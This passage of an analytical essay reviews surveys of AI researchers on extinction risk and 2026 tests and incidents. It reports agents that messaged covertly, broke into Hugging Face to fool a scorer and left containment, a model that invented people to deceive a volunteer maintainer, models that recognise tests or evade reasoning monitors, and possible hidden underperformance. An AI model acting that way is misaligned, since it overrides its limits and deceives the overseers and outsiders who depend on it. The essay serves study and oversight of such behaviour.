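| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
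| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

In the last step, the team removed the fifth of completed surveys in which the respondent had not ticked a consent form.

The same choice affects the latest AI Impacts survey. Its 2,052 replies are 10.3% of the people it invited, while the 1,580 it analysed are 8.0%. The second figure is a little low because it excludes ineligible people from the replies but not from the invitations, and presumably many who did not reply were ineligible too. If the same share of repliers and non-repliers was ineligible, the response rate among eligible researchers was still 10.3%. On any of these counts, AI Impacts had a higher response rate than the London team, but at least 85% of the people it invited in either year did not take part.

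A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply would answer differently from those who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 invited researchers reply, and their mean estimate is 18%. The survey is accurate if the other 900 would also have averaged 18%, but if they would have averaged 5%, the true mean is only 6.3%. That would still be an alarming risk, though about a third of the published figure.

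To avoid such a bias, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the subject of the 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who cared about extinction would have no special reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that few sceptics quit when they reached the extinction question. Only about 10% of the sample were researchers with a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The London team did not pay respondents, and Grace complains that it reported no attempt to measure how they differed from everyone else.

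The project found that women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the overall figure.

Respondents who had thought about smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little" gave a median estimate of 5% in 2023, the same as everyone else's. This is Grace's best evidence, and a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result by taking part in greater numbers. But these respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, so the estimate may depend little on what people know about AI.

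The two teams also surveyed different groups. AI Impacts chose authors from the most selective conferences and journals, while the London list included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who only use it. AI Impacts calls its 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but that is hard to reconcile with the 4,260 usable answers the London team had collected five months earlier, or with AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, which was also larger. For measuring opinion in the field, though, who replied matters more than how many did, because even 100,000 volunteers could all lean the same way.

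### Twenty-four risks in three rounds

The Delphi method is meant to improve expert judgements by letting experts learn from one another. Each person answers anonymously and gives reasons, then sees the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

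*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carried on as they were, and one in which they adopted pragmatic measures against the risks.

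The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. The risks with the highest average severity were AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability to copy itself (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe), and competition between developers or states (16.6%). With pragmatic measures in place, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competition was no longer among them, so the experts apparently think that governments and companies can reduce that risk.

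AI that pursues goals in conflict with human values was one of the 24 risks. It was not among the five most severe if nothing changed. With reasonable precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%, so the panel's estimate for this one was between 5% and 10%. That is similar to the medians from AI Impacts, but it covers only five years and a much milder kind of catastrophe. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (as a single hurricane has in the United States), or lasting, civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

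This broad definition makes the percentages hard to interpret. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could fall into several categories, so the combined chance is lower. It can't be lower than 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The percentages also don't distinguish between $100 billion in losses somewhere in the world economy and a million deaths by 2030. A high chance of the first is quite believable, but a similar chance of the second would be an astonishing claim. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

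The panel also judged who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for addressing it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines vulnerability by how much people interact with or rely on AI systems and how badly a failure would hurt them. It defines responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a part in causing the harm. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI, and to governments, regulators and the bodies that set technical standards.

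That is not unusual. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, but an airline whose plane crashes loses the plane, customers and perhaps its licence, so it has strong reasons of its own to keep passengers safe. Saeri and colleagues think such reasons are weaker in AI because the people who could reduce the risks bear less of the harm. The two racing companies in the earlier example had the same problem, since their payoffs didn't include effects on the public. The panel's judgement supports Nelson and Acemoglu's complaint that the people who live with AI have little say over it. However, many panel members are also named as authors on the study, and many work on AI risk or governance and may have agreed with that complaint before the study began.

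### Experts compared with the public

The best-known comparison of experts with the public is a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were also much more hopeful about AI's effect on medical care, education and the economy. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

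The London survey found a similar difference between its researchers and people in Britain whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed in 2023. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers did not think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

The researchers and the public largely agreed about harms. Asked to choose from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The researchers came from all over the world and the public only from Britain, but the team found no substantial difference when it looked at the British researchers separately.

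So experts and the public disagree mainly about how much AI will benefit people. This makes it hard to explain the public's doubts as ignorant fear of a technology experts know to be safe. Someone who shares the experts' worries but expects little benefit has a coherent reason to be less enthusiastic than they are. The public also doesn't seem to expect more powerful AI than experts do. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting study in which the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

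A disagreement over copyright shows how AI practitioners' own interests may affect their views. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 practitioners, drawn from academia and industry, and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train models on public material without the copyright holder's consent. About 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners were against it, while 4% of the public and 31% of the practitioners were in favour. Loakman and Lin point out that easier access to data could help practitioners' research and careers, while many other people fear that AI will replace them.

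Loakman and Lin recruited a small, mostly European sample, partly through their own contacts and Reddit, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference between 31% and 4% is too large to be due to chance, although a different method of recruitment might change it. It is relevant to the third comparison, between developers' principles and the values of the people affected, because practitioners who write rules for AI may sincerely believe they are weighing everyone's interests fairly and still give more weight to their own.

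### Researchers on the pace of development

Researchers who expect a serious risk from AI do not necessarily want its development to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Researchers agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

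Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey, in which four in ten respondents did not think AI should develop as quickly as possible and 29% did. This was probably the London survey, which also asked whether AI that matches people at most tasks is inevitable. A researcher who is content with the current pace could also object to "as quickly as possible", so the result is not necessarily more cautious than the one from AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding about the direction of development rather than its speed. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly.

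In a survey that made the news in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. The survey was almost certainly a poll by Cybernews, a technology publication. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the Cybernews poll, puts the share who wanted to slow down at nearly 40%. If both reports describe the same poll, at least another 10% wanted to stop altogether.

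Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. Even if it had picked them at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share could easily be below half. Its respondents also held some unusual opinions. About 22% thought that AI can already match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 26% thought it can already improve itself with little human help.

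Still, this is the only one of these surveys of AI researchers that took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nearly two thirds of respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect in the long run, while 29% expected a bad one.

Comparing the 34% who wanted a slower pace in 2024 with the majority in 2026 can't show whether researchers have turned against the race, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Researchers may have done so, since a lot happened between the surveys. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its own question.

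The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% thought the governance of AI would be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. The case that the gap is manageable rests largely on the hope that institutions will have time to adapt. Foreign policy experts know more than most computer scientists about how governments respond to new problems, though they may not be good judges of how fast AI will advance.

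### How much an expert's estimate is worth

Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be alive afterward to check the estimate. Researchers who build AI systems learn from daily experience how well a training method works, but they can't learn from that work whether a 10% estimate of extinction risk should have been 1% or 30%.

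One alternative is to ask people who have forecast other events well. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave roughly a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. Kauk notes that estimates from the best general forecasters and the specialists in that tournament differed by about a factor of ten. It is unclear whether the specialists' greater knowledge of AI or the forecasters' record of good judgement on questions that resolve within a few years matters more for predicting an unprecedented catastrophe. Asking more people from either group would make that group's average more precise but wouldn't settle which group was right.

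Survey questions are more useful when people can observe the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Anyone will be able to check the outcome against a published index of democracy. Forecasts for next year could be even more useful, because experts who repeatedly got them right would deserve more trust on longer-term questions.

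Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was also 10%. Nine in ten of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models probably learned the number from their training text, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. People who ask a chatbot for a second opinion are therefore likely to hear the survey results again, and those who try several could wrongly conclude that the researchers agree.

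The surveys show that serious worry about AI is common among the people who study it, including many who expect it to do more good than harm. Concern about losing control of AI is not a fringe belief in the field, but experts do not agree that a disaster is coming. Whether AI is moving away from human values depends on how models and companies behave, which researchers outside the leading companies can only partly observe.

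Researchers inside those companies see more, but surveys reach few of them. AI Impacts finds people to survey through conferences where these companies now publish less, so it thinks its sample includes too few of their researchers. Palisade Research has tried to fill the gap by filming interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the first twelve interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that too many of them come from safety teams. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be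 suspicious of her because the company pays her salary.

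## How models behave: tests and incidents as signs

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside AI companies, but they can study how models behave. This evidence bears on the first two comparisons: whether a model does what the person directing it asked, and whether it follows its developer's published principles. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers try to get a model to misbehave, and some comes from unplanned incidents, though the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

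### How researchers build a behavioural test

A behavioural test needs a scenario, a list of permitted actions, a scoring rule and a number of runs. In one invented example, an agent has to balance a firm's accounts by five o'clock, using only the ledger. An invoice it needs is in a colleague's mailbox, and the tester has left the colleague's password in a shared folder. The agent can break the rule by reading the mailbox and finish the accounts, or it can report that it can't finish.

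A model generates its words partly at random and may behave differently each time, so the tester runs the scenario 200 times. In four runs the agent opens the mailbox. In another 14 it copies the password into its notes but never uses it. The failure rate is 2% if only opening the mailbox counts as a failure and 9% if copying the password counts too, so a published rate means little without the scoring rule.

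The rate also applies only to that scenario. An agent whose accounts already balance has no use for a password, and testers looking for faults choose situations where they expect to find them. For instance, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, reports that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. That is no reason to expect the same rate on a short task such as summarising a letter.

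### Seven hundred agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to the instructions, an agent using any other method would fail. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart.

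Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

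Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these flags because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the test's answers and didn't know they were hacking.

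The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The agents broke into another company to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

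This is an unusually well-documented case of specification gaming because the agents' written reasoning survives. (Words like "believed" and "knew" are shorthand here for what that reasoning contains.) Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

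The agents failed to follow their instructions, but not because they misunderstood the instructions. Fortune's suggestion that the agents didn't know what they were doing is hard to reconcile with the transcripts.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives, which Wijk and colleagues had no time to check in detail. Many transcripts ran to millions of pieces of text, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent had plainly been deceptive. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at the days around the attack, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training.

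### A habit that training rewarded

OpenAI investigated that part itself and traced the behaviour to May. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet, failed, and left a file in a shared system. Within a week, other agents were using the same system to leave one another requests for help.

Training sometimes rewarded this kind of resourcefulness. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. The agent took control of a part of the system it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and earned a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed forbidden systems more and more often. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't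 have, rose sharply.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with more time to work on a problem were also more likely to join in.

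OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the shared system to communicate, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the system, and OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator powers over it. The company fixed the weakness that had allowed this and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these lapses as the main story. They explain why the damage spread as far as it did, but not why the agents were trying to get out.

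### Ten runs in 122

Anthropic also had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

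The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
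|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

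The case is more relevant to the second comparison than to the first. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone, so it is debatable whether Mythos 5 disobeyed. But Anthropic's constitution asks its models to be honest and to avoid harming outsiders, and Mythos 5 fell well short of both when it invented people to deceive a volunteer.

The 8.2% rate (10 of 122 runs) comes from conditions unlike ordinary use, so a business that uses Mythos 5 for its invoices should not expect fraud at that rate. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the models could do. The task was very hard and of a kind most people never ask for, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the test.

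The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages inviting others to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't be counted as 19 separate cases. The figures in the table therefore give some reason to suspect that Mythos 5 is worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't establish how much worse.

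### What no failures can show

The five other models did nothing wrong in 44 runs between them, but they could still fail several percent of the time. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. By that standard, 44 clean runs would not be surprising unless the failure rate were above about 6.6%, or one run in 15.

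When a model has no failures in a large number of runs, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three. A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

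Even this assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it misses half, the limit after 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6%. The million uses also have to resemble the test, so a clean record on bookkeeping is weak evidence about hacking.

Failures can also spread from one agent to others. In a hypothetical case, one agent in 10,000 would start a secret message board if left alone. A test with 1,000 separate runs would probably miss this, but a company that then launched 30,000 agents together would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one board. In July, a single board attracted more than 50 agents within hours. Testing agents one at a time can't show how many would join a board that another agent had started.

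### What the developers report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, cover many tests and so provide far more evidence than any single incident. The results are mostly encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative, made things up less often and flattered users less. It was slightly worse at resisting harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it, and it moralised slightly more. Anthropic ranks it below the company's recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment.

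Yet a Mythos model was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI reported. Both findings can be true, since a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more harm when it does. Anthropic seems to accept something like this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the risk from misalignment very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

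*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions how much confidence the card's tests deserve. Models from the same family do much of the judging, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The tests also rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced its answer. The essay argues that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

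OpenAI claims similar progress for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September. Its *Safety overview* concludes that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI's tests seem to suggest the opposite. In a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

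Those figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Sol finished about one attempt in six while Astra finished nearly three in four, the results would be close to AISI's. Astra would then be more dangerous in that setting without being any more inclined to break rules. Counting attempts as well as successes would show whether this happened.

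OpenAI has also acted on bad results. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised, a failure on the first comparison. This result deserves more weight than most of what developers publish about themselves, because a company loses money by giving up a launch, whereas a good score in a system card helps sell a model. It also suggests that developers can't rely on each new model to be the "most aligned so far".

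### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort alignment tests, just as drivers who slow down when they spot a police car would distort a speed survey taken from that car. Researchers look for it in a model's written reasoning, where remarks such as "this is probably a test" sometimes appear, or in the model's internal activity.

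In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may have come from the model's awareness of being tested.

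Anthropic ran a more direct experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. It reported modest increases in certain kinds of misbehaviour, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. So recognising tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

Signs that models recognise tests have since become more common. Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and as usual otherwise, the tests would still measure its usual behaviour in the other 58.9% of samples. Its true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.7 times the measured rate, a difference unlikely to make a dangerous model look safe.

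The correction could be much larger if models recognise tests mainly in the scenarios designed to tempt them to misbehave. A password left in a shared folder, for example, looks like a trap. A model that recognised 95% of these traps and behaved perfectly in them would misbehave 20 times as often in real life as in the test. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case 41.1% is too low.

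A model can also do harm by mistaking a real situation for a test. AISI isn't sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks the internet is part of a game may do things to a stranger that it would not do if it knew the stranger was real. If that is what happened, the agents' good behaviour in normal use would be more trustworthy than the incident suggests, but testing them with a live internet connection would be a serious risk.

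Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect any of this, and it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's system card for Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes could. Forkast adds that monitors that watch only the model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol. But Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that this was already happening on safety work. His worry remains a suspicion, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that told the model to evade.

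### Bad aims or bad tests

The tests and incidents may show that training has given models aims that conflict with what people want. Another possible explanation is that people set impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and left gaps in the containment, and the models exploited those gaps as they kept trying to complete the tasks. A few experiments would help distinguish between these explanations.

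| Experiment | Result if poor design is to blame | Result if training has produced bad aims |
|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable | Rule-breaking almost stops | It continues wherever cheating is easier |
| State the limits clearly | Agents respect them | Agents respect them mainly when they expect a check |
| Make breaking out useless for the score | Agents stay put | Some still gather access and passwords |
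| Test successive versions during training | The rate stays level | The rate rises |

Partial evidence already favours poor design as the explanation. Unsolved tasks dominated the July message board. After the break-in, OpenAI also ran an experiment using the instructions and software that surround its models in its public products, and the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the original rate had been 5%, a 100-fold drop would leave about 500 cases in a million, all in a hacking test that few customers would ever run.

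Other evidence is harder to blame on design. AISI found that some agents acted against real people even when they had the information to solve the task properly. ExploitGym's instructions did state a limit, and the agents put great effort into getting round it. OpenAI's records show that forbidden behaviour increased during training because training rewarded it. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. But on 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

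The record best fits a learned tendency to get a task marked as complete, even when the agent recognises that it is crossing a line. It is not evidence of hostility or a general wish for power. In July the agents schemed constantly against the automatic scorer but rarely tried to hide from people, and at least one held back from deleting Hugging Face's machines. Some even ruined their own chances of passing to collect information for the others, which is odd for a system that cares only about its own score. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, and that may have carried over. Poor design determined when the agents acted on this tendency, and poor containment determined how much damage they did.

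This is an example of the pessimists' first premise, about rewards that stand in for what people want, in systems capable of real harm. Whether the problem could become worse depends on the answers to questions that METR wants investigators to ask after every incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these include whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. To answer them, investigators need the agents' reasoning and training history, which developers seldom share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack even the reasoning.

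The obvious next step would be to repeat the test on the research model behind the July attack, with solvable tasks and secure containment. When Wijk and colleagues did their work, neither they nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it.

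## What companies do and what the public wants

The fourth comparison, between what the industry is doing and what the public wants, needs evidence beyond behavioural tests, because a model could pass every test while its developer built more powerful systems faster than most people wanted. Some of that evidence comes from whether companies keep their promises, where they put their staff and computing power, and what their employees ask for. Opinion polls show roughly what the public wants.

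### Promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore doesn't require a pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

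According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models, although Anthropic still sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

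In the example of two racing companies, slowing down alone brought the worst payoff, so companies unsurprisingly dropped these pledges. But OpenAI and Anthropic then each stopped some of their work between July and November without waiting for an agreement, which the example doesn't predict.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | Yes |
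| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | No; due to start in January |

Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

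OpenAI's summer pauses were partial. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that smaller training runs continued while the largest one waited. The September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own restricted systems. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training.

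Outsiders have checked only some of this work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards in live use, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

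Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about it. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He also said no incident had prompted the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

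Six weeks is a modest delay given the speed of the field. METR's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply that the length of task a model can complete has doubled about every five months. At that rate, falling six weeks behind would shorten the tasks a company's models could complete by about 17%. The delay is larger relative to the gap between competitors. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), notes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it.

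The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months, the wait would keep the newest one out of capability research about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog does accept that there was a delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed as "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company was still releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the essay.

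The pauses show that both companies will delay valuable work in some circumstances. OpenAI stopped after its security failed and Anthropic stopped to raise its own standards, so neither case shows a company responding to public opinion. Without a binding pledge, outsiders cannot know whether either company would stop again if it had more to lose.

### Staff and computing power

There is only partial public information, and no good estimate, of how the leading companies divide their spending between safety and capability. The two are also hard to separate, since some safety work makes a model more capable.

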